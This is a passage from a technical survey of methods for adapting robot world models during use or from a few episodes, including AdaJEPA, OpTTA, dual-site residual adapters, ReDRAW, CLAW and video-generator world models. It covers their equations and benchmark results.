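Wang and colleagues found that the choice of layers to update made little difference for new shapes, even when they froze the encoder. Updating only the predictor worked less well for visual shifts and new mazes. The first predictor layer was the best choice in new mazes, probably because it is closest to the incoming latent state and action. LoRA on the whole model also beat the frozen model, but didn't consistently beat updating a few selected layers.

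The right learning rate depends on the number of gradient steps. A rate five times the one used in training worked well with a single step but could overshoot with several. The choice of buffer mattered less. Across buffer designs, success ranged from 81% to 87% on a familiar T-shaped block and from 35% to 44% on an unfamiliar square one, and updating without a buffer still worked better than leaving the model frozen.

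The update added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning, which itself took 0.24 to 9.5 seconds depending on the model and planner. Adapted agents needed no more rounds than frozen ones to reach the goal, and often needed fewer.

Wang and colleagues then varied the amount of pretraining data. With 1,000 training trajectories of a single shape, the frozen model succeeded in 28.1% of episodes on that shape, and adaptation raised this to 60.8%. With 16,000 trajectories, the frozen model reached 43.5% and the adapted model reached 77%. Adaptation can therefore replace a good deal of pretraining data, but more data still helps. For unfamiliar shapes, the variety of the data mattered more than the amount. With 16,000 trajectories in total, adapted models succeeded in 51.9% of episodes if the data covered four shapes and 45.8% if it covered one.

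### Better planning without better predictions

Zou and colleagues quadrupled the learning rate to test whether these gains come from better predictions by the updated model. The one-step prediction error on trajectories kept out of the updates rose by 29% to 106%, depending on the shape, but the planning gain grew from 25.4 to 29.9 points.

To find out what the update was doing, they compared the frozen and adapted models' predictions for 64 candidate plans and averaged the differences. This gives the part of the change that all the candidates share. They then added this shared shift to the frozen model's predictions, or subtracted it from the adapted model's, and ran the agent again:

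| Model used for planning | Success |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 34.1% |
| Adapted | 59.6% |
| Frozen, with the shared shift added | 58.0% |
| Adapted, with the shared shift removed | 33.5% |

Almost all of the gain came from the shared shift. Moving every prediction by the same amount has the same effect as moving the goal the opposite way, so AdaJEPA mostly corrected the planner's target. The direction of the shift was essential, since a random shift of the same size had no detectable effect and the reversed shift lowered success by 10.7 points.

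An even simpler correction recovered 78% of AdaJEPA's gain on this task. Zou and colleagues added the average error over the last five executed chunks to every prediction, without changing any weights. The same correction gave no detectable gain on LeWM, a small world model trained from pixels, so it isn't a general replacement.

On LeWM, the benefit also depended on how thoroughly the planner searched. Adaptation added about 21 points when the planner refined its candidates once, made almost no difference at 12 rounds of refinement, and hurt performance at 30. On the block-pushing model, the gain persisted even at 100 rounds. Results at one search setting can therefore be a poor guide to how much adaptation will help at another.

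More accurate predictions do not always lead to more successful planning. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, after finding that one-step accuracy did not always track performance on the task. A survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the problem to a difference in objectives, since the model is trained to predict accurately while the agent needs to make good decisions.

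### A perfect record and the wrong route

Updating during use adds a difficulty because the agent sees the outcomes of only the actions that the planner chose. For example, at a fork, a robot's model might predict that the left corridor ends 4 metres from the goal and that the right one is a dead end 6 metres from it, when the right corridor actually leads straight to the goal.

The planner chooses left, and the robot ends up 4 metres from the goal, exactly as the model predicted. The prediction loss is zero, so its gradient is zero and the update doesn't change the model. The planner therefore chooses left again every time the robot returns to the fork, and the robot never reaches the goal even though the model's predictions are always correct.

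A real neural network is a little less stuck than this. Its predictions for different actions share weights, so training on an error for one action also changes the predictions for others. But those changes aren't guaranteed to make the other predictions more accurate.

*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) recounts how control theorists studied this trap in the 1970s. They considered a controller that repeatedly fits the most likely model to its data and then acts optimally according to that model. Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that the fitted model generally becomes correct only about the actions the controller keeps taking.

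In 1982, Kumar and Becker noticed that the remaining errors are lopsided. Let $p$ be the true dynamics, $\hat p$ the model on which the controller settles and $\hat\pi$ the best policy according to $\hat p$. Write $J(p,\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under dynamics $p$, and $J^*(p)$ for the highest reward possible under $p$. Then

$$J^*(\hat p) = J(\hat p, \hat\pi) = J(p, \hat\pi) \le J^*(p).$$

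The first equality holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat p$. The second holds because the model is correct about everything $\hat\pi$ does. The inequality holds because some other policy may do better in reality. So the model can underestimate the best achievable result but can't overestimate it. If the model had overrated a corridor enough to make it look best, the controller would have gone there and discovered the mistake, but it never tests a corridor that the model underrates. At the fork, the model predicts that the controller can get no closer than 4 metres from the goal, when it can actually reach it.

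Kumar and Becker's remedy was to bias the model the other way. Their method, reward-biased maximum likelihood, favours models under which a high reward is possible. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, write the objective as

$$\hat p_t = \arg\max_{p}\Big\{ \alpha(t)\,J^*(p) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\Big\},$$

where $s_i$, $a_i$ and $s'_i$ are the state before, the action and the state after in the $i$-th transition. The sum measures how well a model fits the $t$ transitions observed so far, and the other term is the bonus for optimism. The weight $\alpha(t)$ must shrink to zero, so that evidence eventually settles whatever the agent has tested, but $t\,\alpha(t)$ must grow without limit, so that the bonus stays strong enough to get promising alternatives tested. A weight of $1/\sqrt{t}$ does both. After 100 transitions it is 0.1 and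 $t\,\alpha(t)$ is 10, and after 10,000 they are 0.01 and 100. Kumar and Becker proved that a controller of this kind reaches the best possible long-run average reward.

The same idea frees the robot at the fork. Let $d_L$ and $d_R$ be the predicted distances from the goal after going left and right. Add the average squared distance to the prediction loss, with a fixed weight of 0.1:

$$(d_L-4)^2 + 0.1\cdot\frac{d_L^2+d_R^2}{2}.$$

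With a learning rate of 0.5, each update lowers $d_R$ by 5%, because no observation counteracts the decrease. The observed distance of 4 metres keeps $d_L$ at about 3.81. After nine updates, $d_R$ falls from 6 to 3.78, so the planner tries the right corridor and the robot reaches the goal. If the right corridor had really been a dead end, the robot would have wasted one trip, and the prediction loss would then have pushed $d_R$ back towards 6.

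### OpTTA: adding the goal to the loss

Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, brought this idea to AdaJEPA. Their method, Optimistic Test-Time Adaptation (OpTTA), keeps the AdaJEPA loop and changes the loss to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OpTTA}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \alpha_k\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}$ is the average predicted distance from the goal over the 200 candidate plans in the planner's final round. The planner normally lowers this distance by changing the actions. OpTTA holds the actions fixed and changes the predictor's weights, so that the same actions appear to lead closer to the goal.

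Taken too far, this would produce a model in which every action reaches the goal. OpTTA limits the danger by tying the optimism to the size of the prediction gradient. At replanning round $k$ of at most 30,

$$\alpha_k = \sqrt{\frac{k}{30}}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\|}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}\|},$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The planning term's share of the gradient is about 32% as large as the prediction term's in round 3 and 71% as large in round 15. One consequence is that $\alpha_k$ is zero when the prediction gradient is exactly zero, so OpTTA itself would not free the robot at the idealised fork. Real models always have some prediction error. Even a small one is enough, because OpTTA restarts its optimiser, Adam, at each update, and Adam's first step is about the same size whether the gradient is large or small.

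Mete and colleagues compared the two methods on three world models: LeWM, DINO-WM (which uses a frozen image encoder) and temporal straightening, the design Wang and colleagues used. The table shows success after up to 30 rounds when only the predictor adapts. In Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm has to reach a set position, and in TwoRoom, an agent has to pass through a doorway into another room.

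| World model, task and shift | Frozen | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, block pushing, altered images | 58.5% | 62.4% | 68.5% |
| LeWM, Reacher, altered images | 52.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, altered images | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| Temporal straightening, block pushing, altered images | 47.8% | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| DINO-WM, block pushing, altered images | 45.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
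| Temporal straightening, recolored objects | 38.1% | 40.8% | 55.2% |
| Temporal straightening, new block shapes | 34.7% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| Temporal straightening, maze with changed mass or damping | 85.6% | 87.6% | 89.2% |

On average, OpTTA gained 13.5 points over the frozen model and AdaJEPA gained 6.9. When the encoder also adapted, OpTTA's gain stayed at 13.5 points and AdaJEPA's rose to 7.5.

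Part of OpTTA's lead over AdaJEPA depends on which predictor layer each method updates. On darkened images of the block-pushing task, AdaJEPA succeeded in 44.7% of episodes when it updated the last layer, the default in the comparison, and in 68.7% when it updated the first. OpTTA succeeded in 76.0% with the last layer. It therefore led by 31 points when both methods updated the default layer, and by 7 points when each updated its better layer. On Reacher, AdaJEPA did better with the default layer, and OpTTA led by about 5 points.

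The evidence that optimism causes the improvement is fairly good. When Mete and colleagues reversed the sign of the planning term, which makes the model slightly pessimistic, the success rate fell below AdaJEPA's on both tasks they tried, to 32.7% on block pushing and 60.7% on Reacher. OpTTA's model also didn't consistently predict the agent's own transitions better than AdaJEPA's did. On Reacher, it was more accurate along a successful route that the agent had never taken, as the fork example would suggest. On block pushing, the two models were about equally accurate along such a route, so the explanation has weaker support for that task.

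When Zou and colleagues removed the shared shift in their two LeWM tests of OpTTA, most or all of the gain remained. The planning term must therefore also change how the predictions differ between candidate plans. AdaJEPA's update changed these differences too, but with little effect.

The extra time is small for compact models. OpTTA's update took about 20 milliseconds longer than AdaJEPA's on LeWM and temporal straightening. On DINO-WM, whose latent states are far larger, it added 2.3 seconds to a planning step of about 3 seconds. Using only the 30 best candidates cut this to 0.35 seconds.

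### TwoRoom and the cost of starting over

TwoRoom is the exception in the table, since both methods did worse than no adaptation. With altered images, AdaJEPA lowered success by 3.4 points and OpTTA by 3.8. Blur was among the worst cases, where success fell from 68.7% to 63.1% under AdaJEPA and 62.5% under OpTTA. Even with normal images, where the frozen model succeeded in 93.6% of episodes, AdaJEPA lowered success by 0.4 points and OpTTA by 2.4. Adapting the encoder as well did not fix the problem. Mete and colleagues do not identify the cause. Neither method is safe to switch on until the operator has tested it on the task at hand.

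Resetting after each episode is another weakness when a change is permanent. In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested AdaJEPA on eight more severe dynamics shifts, such as one that rotates every movement command by 90 degrees. They had no goal images, so they replaced the distance to the goal with a frozen reward head. On a scale from 0 to 1, AdaJEPA scored 0.297 on average and the frozen model scored 0.267.

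They then compared two versions of a similar method that made the same number of updates. One returned to the pretrained weights after every episode, and the other kept its updates over 500 episodes. The best average scores were 0.289 with the reset and 0.729 without it. The version without the reset also did better in TwoRoom, where it scored about 0.79 on both dynamics shifts, compared with 0.60 and 0.22 with the reset. So a world model can adapt in TwoRoom, at least when the dynamics change and the images do not.

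A model that keeps its updates loses the protection of being reset. Zhang and colleagues' main method also keeps its updates. When they trained it for 500 episodes with no shift, its best Reacher score was 0.95, compared with almost 1.00 for the frozen model. They did not test whether a model that had adapted to a shift still worked after the old dynamics returned.

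## Adapting a world model from a few episodes

An agent that faces a lasting change, such as a heavier load or a worn motor, can record a few episodes under the new conditions, fit a correction to its world model, and then keep using the corrected model without further updates. The main danger is overfitting, in which the model learns accidental features of those few episodes. These errors persist because the agent doesn't update the model again.

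### Reusing old recordings

Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, pretrained a world model on recordings of a real robot arm, then finetuned it on 20 new attempts by the arm, without using a simulator. Finetuning updated every part of the model, and half of each training batch came from the old recordings. Several value functions scored each action, and the planner subtracted a multiple of their standard deviation from the predicted return to avoid plans whose value was uncertain. A plan with a predicted return of 10 and a penalty of 3 would rank below one with a return of 8 and a penalty of 0.5.

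This caution is the opposite of OpTTA's optimism. It keeps the arm away from actions that look good only because of model errors, but may leave better ones untried. Feng and colleagues expect the penalty to fade as new data make the value functions agree. In 20 attempts, the success rate for picking up an object among unfamiliar distracting objects rose from 22% to 67%. When the target object had a new color, the success rate stayed at 0%.

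Pretraining a larger and more general model did not make fine-tuning reliable. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*, Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025) pretrained world models with 280 million parameters on 60,000 simulated trajectories from six kinds of robot, but plain fine-tuning failed to speed up learning on many tasks. They attribute this to the mismatch between old and new data, which causes several problems. The model is inaccurate in states that the old data did not cover. An agent that rarely finds a reward collects a narrow set of new data, and training on it makes the model forget what it had learned. The policy also trains in imagined episodes that start from recorded states, so narrow data limit what it can practise.

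As a remedy, they first retrieve old trajectories that resemble the new ones. The encoder turns the first image of each trajectory into a vector, and they select the old trajectories whose vectors are closest to those of the new episodes. They then train on these together with the new data. On three of the four tasks they checked, all of the 500 closest trajectories were relevant. For opening a door, 84% of the closest 250 and 68% of the closest 500 were relevant. Some of the irrelevant ones showed the robot closing, locking or unlocking a door, which may look much the same in the first image.

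The remedy also includes a second policy that learns to imitate the retrieved trajectories. It takes control for random stretches of some episodes, mostly early in training, which leads the agent into useful states. With 150,000 new samples per task, the full method scored nearly twice as high across 72 tasks as methods that learned from scratch. It is less clear how much the similarity of the retrieved trajectories matters. The team reports that the method remained robust on three manipulation tasks when they replaced growing shares of the trajectories, up to 100%, with dissimilar ones.

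A few episodes provide far fewer than 150,000 samples. When only dozens of frames are available, a common approach is to freeze the pretrained model and train a small addition to it.

### Corrections inside the predictor and on its output

Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, adapted a real robot from three episodes containing 24 frames in total. The robot arm pushed a box across a table to a marker. In one test, a hidden weight moved the box's centre of mass to the right, so the same push had a different effect. In another, a cloth under half of the track gave the two sides of the box different friction. With the frozen world model, the robot succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (86.7%) under normal conditions, in none with the hidden weight, and in one of 30 with the cloth.

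The world model is related to the one by Assran and colleagues and uses two cameras. Its encoder turns each image into 196 patches of 1,280 numbers each, and its predictor has a separate branch for each camera. Each branch has 24 stacked blocks, which represent each patch with 1,024 numbers. The planner looks only one step ahead, so prediction errors can't compound.

Suliga and colleagues freeze all of this and add corrections at two sites, which is why they call the method dual-site adaptation. Inside the predictor, every block gets two residual adapters. An adapter takes the 1,024 numbers $h$ that represent a patch at that point and computes

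$$h' = h + A(h), \qquad A(h) = c \odot W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{GELU}\big(W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{LN}(h)\big).$$

LN rescales the numbers to a standard range, $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses them to 128, GELU is a fixed nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result to 1,024 numbers again. The vector $c$ sets the strength of the correction for each number. On the predictor's output, a small network $R$ corrects each predicted patch:

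$$\tilde z_{t+1} = \hat z_{t+1} + R(\hat z_{t+1}).$$

Both camera branches share $R$. $R$ receives the predicted patch but not the action, so it can't distinguish between two actions that lead to the same prediction.

The team reports 29.2 million trainable parameters, which matches the count from the layer sizes. The two matrices in each adapter hold $2 \times 131{,}072 = 262{,}144$ weights, and standard biases, normalisation weights and the vector $c$ add 4,224. There are two adapters in each of 24 blocks, in two branches, so the 96 adapters have 25.6 million parameters in total. The output network has another 3.7 million. The unrounded counts add up to 29.24 million, or 4.53% of the size of the frozen predictor.

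If the three episodes were equally long, their 24 frames gave 21 transitions, whose target frames contain about 10.5 million numbers in total. So the corrections still have more adjustable parameters than there are numbers to predict, and many of those numbers barely change from one frame to the next.

Zero initialisation and very short training limit the danger of overfitting. As with LoRA, each correction has no effect at first, because its last layer starts at zero. Only the last layer starts this way, because if $W_{\text{down}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ were both zero, their gradients would be zero too and the adapter would never learn.

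Training follows each of the three episodes and has two phases. First, the inner adapters train for 25 gradient steps on predictions one and two steps ahead. They then stay fixed while the output network trains for 25 steps on the corrected predictions, so it learns only from errors the inner adapters left behind. The procedure takes 150 gradient steps in total and needs neither rewards nor knowledge of what changed. After the third episode, both corrections stay fixed.

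The simulated success rates in the table are averages over three separate adaptations with 50 runs each, and the real ones come from 30 runs. Suliga and colleagues tried the single-site adapters only in simulation, and they could not simulate the cloth faithfully.

| Method | Simulation, hidden weight | Real robot, hidden weight | Real robot, cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
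| Full fine-tuning | 28.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| LoRA | 32.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| Inner adapters only | 18.0% | – | – |
| Output network only | 24.0% | – | – |
| Both sites, trained together | 44.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Both sites, trained in two phases | 56.7% | 90.0% | 100% |

The evidence for dual-site adaptation comes from the hidden weight, since full fine-tuning handled the cloth equally well. With the weight, dual-site adaptation succeeded in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 9 for LoRA and 6 for full fine-tuning. The evidence for using two phases is weaker, because the difference between 27 and 24 successes could easily be chance.

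The two corrections also seem to work much better together, reaching 56.7% in simulation compared with 18% and 24% separately. Suliga and colleagues observed that internal corrections often moved the box in the right direction but could be unstable, while output corrections moved it more steadily but sometimes in the wrong direction.

The simulated result is much lower than the real one, even though the simulated robot adapted from 75 frames. The team does not explain the difference, but the two set-ups differed in several details, including the largest movement allowed per step. Results also varied a lot between adaptations. One of the three simulated adaptations reached 72%, which means the other two averaged 49%. A single adaptation could therefore give either kind of result.

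### Lower prediction error, failed pushes

Suliga and colleagues then trained the same corrections on three episodes with the ordinary box, for which the frozen model's predictions were also imperfect. On 306 held-out episodes, this general adapter reduced prediction error 95.3% as much as the hidden-weight adapter for the side camera and 71.7% as much for the wrist camera. But when the robot pushed the box with the hidden weight, it succeeded in only 6% of runs using the general adapter, compared with 72% using the adapter trained on that box.

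So most of the measured improvement in prediction had little to do with the hidden weight. The analysis does not show what the remaining, useful part consists of. Most patches may show the table, the arm and the background, in which case predicting those a little better would lower the average error considerably, while predictions for the few patches that show the box turning stayed wrong.

This is compatible with Zou and colleagues' finding that a shift shared by all candidate plans produced almost all of AdaJEPA's gain, because a shift can be the same for every candidate plan and still be specific to the hidden weight. Suliga and colleagues addressed a different question by comparing corrections learned under different physical conditions.

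The hidden-weight adapter also made the robot worse at its original task, moving the ordinary box, where success was 54.0%, compared with 85.3% for the frozen model in simulation. Removing the adapter restores the old performance, but someone has to notice that the weight is gone. The adapter worked reasonably well when appearance changed, scoring between 54% and 84% with new tables, markers, backgrounds and box colors. It did not transfer between simulation and reality. An adapter trained in simulation scored 0% on the real robot, and one trained on the real robot scored at most 10% in simulation.

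A robot that meets several conditions in turn could keep one correction for each and choose between them. *SE-JEPA* (2026) describes such a system, which stores trajectories from many episodes and trains separate predictors on them, while its fast updates still reset between episodes. When an episode looks unfamiliar, the system starts from whichever predictor, stored or original, has the lowest prediction error. It considers a stored predictor only after that predictor has consistently predicted new trajectories better than the original model. Given the 6% result, prediction error could sometimes select the wrong predictor, so an operator would also want to check task success.

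### Where the correction enters

Other methods also freeze the world model but correct it at different points. ReDRAW (Lanier, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*) changes only the predicted next state. *Sandwich-Residuals* describes small corrections before and after the predictor. It uses the same schedule as AdaJEPA, but its corrections would also suit a few recorded episodes.

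| Method | Where the correction enters | Parameters trained | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suliga and colleagues | Inside every predictor block and on the output | 29.2 million | 24 frames on the real robot, 75 in simulation |
| Lanier and colleagues | On the predicted next state | About 0.5 million | 10,000 steps on the real robot, 40,000 in simulation |
| *Sandwich-Residuals* | Before and after the predictor | 99,520 | At most 20 transitions, all from the current episode |

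Suliga and colleagues' method has the most parameters but used far less data than ReDRAW. The difference in training length is even larger. Suliga and colleagues stopped after 150 gradient steps, while Lanier and colleagues trained ReDRAW for 200,000 steps on the real robot's data and up to 3 million in simulation. A large correction can work with very little data if training stops early enough. ReDRAW limits what the correction can express, so the stopping point matters less.

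In ReDRAW, the latent state consists of 256 variables, each of which takes one of four values. For each variable the predictor outputs four scores, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. ReDRAW adds a correction to the scores:

$$P(z_{t+1}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(z_t, a_t) + \delta(z_t, a_t)\big),$$

where $f$ is the frozen predictor (which has one further input, left out here) and $\delta$ is a network with a single hidden layer of 256 units. Suppose the frozen scores for one variable are 2, 0, 0 and 0. The first value then has a probability of 71% and each of the others about 10%. If the correction is −1, 2, 0 and 0, the scores become 1, 2, 0 and 0. The probability of the first value falls to 22% and that of the second rises to 61%.

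The agent then trains a policy on imagined episodes in the corrected model. As in SimDist, the frozen reward head still works, so the agent needs no rewards from the new environment.

Lanier and colleagues tested ReDRAW on four simulated tasks with altered physics. In one, a steady wind blew on a ball that the agent had to catch in a cup. In another, a constant torque turned a spinner. The other two reversed the effect of every action. Each task had 80 episodes of new data. Fine-tuning the dynamics sometimes helped at first but always overfitted eventually, and sooner when the encoder and decoder were also trained. ReDRAW kept its performance for all 3 million updates, which took one to three days. This stability is useful on a real robot, where an engineer can't keep testing the policy to find the best time to stop training.

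The correction network's small size doesn't fully explain this. Lanier and colleagues also trained networks of the same size to replace the old prediction. All of them did worse than the correction, even those that received the old prediction as an input. Giving $\delta$ more inputs also hurt, probably because the data couldn't rule out all the extra functions it could then represent.

ReDRAW still sometimes overfit with 10,000 steps instead of 40,000, most clearly on the cup task. It also needs informative data. The 80 episodes came from an expert policy for the altered environment, which an engineer would rarely have. Data from random actions were only occasionally enough. As with SimDist, pretraining had to cover a wide range of behaviour, so the team used an exploration method that seeks out states the model predicts poorly.

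*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) discusses the same problem for legged robots. Recordings of a single policy cover a narrow range of states and actions, and outside that range an adapted model makes plausible but wrong predictions. The paper argues that if each policy update is small, the recordings only need to cover behaviour close to the current policy's. Its robots therefore collect data with a pool of different but controllable policies.

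Lanier and colleagues adapted a world model to a real wheeled robot that had to follow a lane, using about 17 minutes of human driving that mixed skilled driving with safe random actions. Without adaptation, the robot could complete laps but strayed far from the centre of the lane, and ReDRAW kept it close. When they reversed the effect of the controls, ReDRAW was the only method that completed laps. This change is large but very regular, and Lanier and colleagues suggest that a correction as simple as ReDRAW's may capture only conceptually simple changes from so little data.

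Correcting the output can't always make up for an input that the predictor processes incorrectly, so *Sandwich-Residuals* corrects both. Before the prediction, a small network corrects the encoded image, and a linear map corrects the encoded action, using the agent's own position and velocity where the model has them. After the prediction, another network corrects the predicted image, and another linear map corrects the predicted position and velocity. The two image networks hold 99,200 of the 99,520 parameters, while the action correction has 210.

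Success rates under two combined shifts show that which side matters depends on the shift. Both the maze and the block-pushing task had blurred images. The maze also had 50 times the normal damping, while in the block-pushing task the controller that moves the pusher had twice its normal gain.

| Corrections in use | Maze | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | 46.8% | 40.4% |
| All | 65.6% | 87.6% |
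| All except the action correction | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| Input side only | 56.4% | 72.0% |
| Output side only | 64.4% | 71.2% |

In the maze, the output side alone was nearly enough. In block pushing, both sides were needed, and the action correction, with only 210 parameters, accounted for 10 points. This makes sense because a change in the controller alters what each command does before anything else happens.

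Across 21 single conditions, success averaged 65.0% with these corrections and 49.2% with the frozen model. AdaJEPA's better variant, which updates between 3.7 and 9.9 million parameters, reached 68.2%. The small corrections did as well as that variant on dynamics shifts and about 4 points worse on the other conditions. If the frozen encoder loses information about an unfamiliar image, a later correction can't recover it. With a red block, every method succeeded less than 15% of the time.

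On a simulated cube-moving task with a different world model, the average gain over the frozen model was 1.3 points with a standard error of 1.5, so the method may not have helped there. The method also saves less computation than one would expect from the parameter count, because training a correction on the input side still requires passing the gradient back through the whole predictor.

### CLAW: generating the correction in one pass

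These methods all learn their correction by gradient descent on the new data. CLAW (Palafox and Fridovich-Keil) moves that learning into pretraining by using a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The agent records three episodes in the new environment, and the hypernetwork turns them into LoRA weights for every layer of the world model in a single pass. The recordings last 7.5 to 75 seconds and contain 300 to 3,000 transitions, depending on the task.

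The hypernetwork first turns each transition into a vector and averages the vectors. A second network reduces the average to a context vector $u$, a list of 64 numbers that identifies the environment. A generator network $G$ then produces the LoRA weights

$$\phi = \phi_0 + G(u),$$

where $\phi_0$ is a template that the hypernetwork learned in pretraining. Producing all the weights at once would require a very large generator, so a small one produces them 64 at a time, with an extra input that specifies which part of the adapter comes next.

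Pretraining rehearses this adaptation many times. For a family of walking robots with 20 different motor strengths, each training step works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks one of the 20 robots.
2. It samples recordings of random actions by that robot, and the hypernetwork generates an adapter from them.
3. It measures the adapted world model's loss on other recordings of the same robot.
4. It updates both the base model and the hypernetwork to reduce this loss.

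The base model therefore learns to be easy to adapt while the hypernetwork learns to adapt it. In use, the base model stays frozen and adaptation requires no gradient steps.

Palafox and Fridovich-Keil compared CLAW with gradient training of LoRA adapters on the same three episodes, for 0 to 10,000 gradient steps. CLAW mostly matched an "oracle" model that received the true environment setting, such as the motor strength, as an extra input. As the number of gradient steps grew, all the gradient-trained models collapsed, and so did the oracle when trained further. The oracle already had the environment setting and had little left to learn from the episodes except noise, so its collapse is good evidence of overfitting.

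Two details make the comparison somewhat less favourable to CLAW. Few engineers would run 10,000 steps on three episodes, and Suliga and colleagues succeeded with 150 steps, which suggests that gradient training can work if it stops early. The recordings also came from random actions, like the hypernetwork's training data. They contain few examples of good behaviour, so a model that fits them closely may become less accurate about the actions a planner would choose.

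### Rank, model size and unfamiliar environments

CLAW improved as the rank of its adapters rose, although larger adapters normally overfit sooner. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil tested this on simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah", with a base model of about 60,000 parameters.

| Method | Adapter parameters | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| CLAW, rank 1 | 1,200 | 547.8 |
| CLAW, rank 2 | 2,400 | 685.8 |
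| CLAW, rank 4 | 4,800 | 721.5 |
| CLAW, rank 8 | 9,600 | 817.3 |
| CLAW, rank 16 | 19,200 | 814.2 |
| CLAW, rank 32 | 38,400 | 917.0 |
| FiLM | 1,280 | 714.3 |
| Context vector as an extra input | – | 556.2 |

FiLM is a simpler adapter that only scales and shifts the values inside the network. It was the better choice when the adapter had to be very small, and CLAW needed almost four times as many parameters to match it.

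The larger adapters probably avoid overfitting because the recordings influence their weights only through the 64 numbers of the context vector. A rank-32 adapter has 38,400 weights, but the hypernetwork generates them all from that vector, using a mapping it learned in pretraining.

These results are weak evidence about the best rank for a large model. The main layers of this base model are only 64 units wide. A rank-32 adapter for a layer of 64 by 64 weights contains $64 \times 32 + 32 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ numbers, as many as the layer itself, so it is hardly low-rank. Performance also changes unevenly from one rank to the next. Ranks 8 and 16 did equally well, and the 95% confidence intervals for ranks 16 and 32 overlap.

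CLAW's most serious limit is that it learns to generate adapters only for environments included in its pretraining. The tests measured how well it identified a member of a known family, such as one of the 20 motor strengths, but didn't include new kinds of change. CLAW could suit a factory that knows which loads and tools its robots will carry. If pretraining included only hard floors, however, a robot that steps onto memory foam would need a method that learns directly from the new transitions.

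The recordings also have to show what changed. If a robot moving at random never touches an object, the recordings contain no information about the object's weight. CLAW also needs rewards in the recordings, at least when only the goal has moved, whereas the residual methods learn from transitions alone. All of CLAW's tests were in simulation and used joint positions and similar measurements as input instead of camera images.

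Adding a hypernetwork to an already pretrained world model may not work as well as training the two together. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil trained a base model on the walker alone, froze it, and then trained a hypernetwork to adapt it to the cheetah. This did worse than training both together, even though the hypernetwork was trained on as much cheetah data as CLAW.

CLAW's advantage over simpler ways of using the context vector also depended on the size of the base model. The advantage was clearest in medium-sized models and disappeared in the largest one, which had about 5 million parameters, because that model could represent both robots without an adapter.

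## Adapting large video models to a new robot

Some groups start with a pretrained video generator up to thousands of times larger than any model in the CLAW tests. It has already learned from huge amounts of video how cups, towels and water usually look and move, but it takes text and pictures as input, not robot commands. Adaptation therefore has to teach it what each command does on a particular robot, using robot recordings, which are scarce compared with ordinary video.

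### From video generator to world model

Many current video generators work by removing noise. An encoder compresses a training video into a long list of numbers $z$. Training mixes $z$ with random noise $\varepsilon$, and the network $v$ learns to predict the difference between the two:

$$z_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,z + \sigma\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \big\| v(z_\sigma, \sigma, c) - (\varepsilon - z)\big\|^2 .$$

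The noise level $\sigma$ runs from 0 (clean video) to 1 (pure noise), and $c$ stands for the other inputs, such as the first frame and a text description. To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, using the network's predictions.

The difficulty of the prediction depends on the noise level. If one of the numbers in $z$ is 2 and its noise is −1, the mixture is 1.7 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and −0.7 at $\sigma = 0.9$. The input is close to the answer at low noise, but at high noise it contains little information about the video, so the network has to rely on $c$.

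Engineers turn the generator into a world model by adding the robot's commands to $c$. A text prompt such as "pick up the fruit" doesn't determine the outcome, because the gripper may grasp the fruit, miss it or knock it away, and all three make a plausible video. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen et al., 2026) shows a case in which the real gripper misses the fruit, but a world model given the same commands generates a convincing video of a successful grasp. Anyone using that model to test a policy would count the failure as a success.

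Training only on expert demonstrations makes such errors more likely. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned six models on expert demonstrations from a simulator, then tested them on other commands the robot could carry out: slightly perturbed expert commands, commands from a learned policy, and expert commands replayed from a different starting state. It compared the gripper's path in each generated video with its path in the simulator. In all six models, the error, which combines position and rotation, was 10 to 35 mm larger for these commands than for expert ones. The share of videos with visible defects, such as a broken or vanishing arm, rose by 3 to 7 percentage points.

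Adding non-expert commands to the training data reduced the average error of Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video model from NVIDIA, from 19.0 to 12.7 mm with the same number of training updates. This is consistent with the results of SimDist, which did badly at inserting pegs when its simulated data contained only expert actions.

### Dianjing: a frozen generator and 65 hours of robot video

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Most of the Way There*, asked how little training a strong video generator needs to become a world model. Their system, Dianjing, freezes MiniMax H3, a generator with 33 billion parameters, and trains about 114 million added parameters, or 0.34% as many. It trains on about 65 hours of video, with the matching commands, from two kinds of two-armed robot. The AgiBot G2 supplied 1,779 episodes of about a minute each, or roughly 30 hours, and YAM supplied the other 2,089 episodes.

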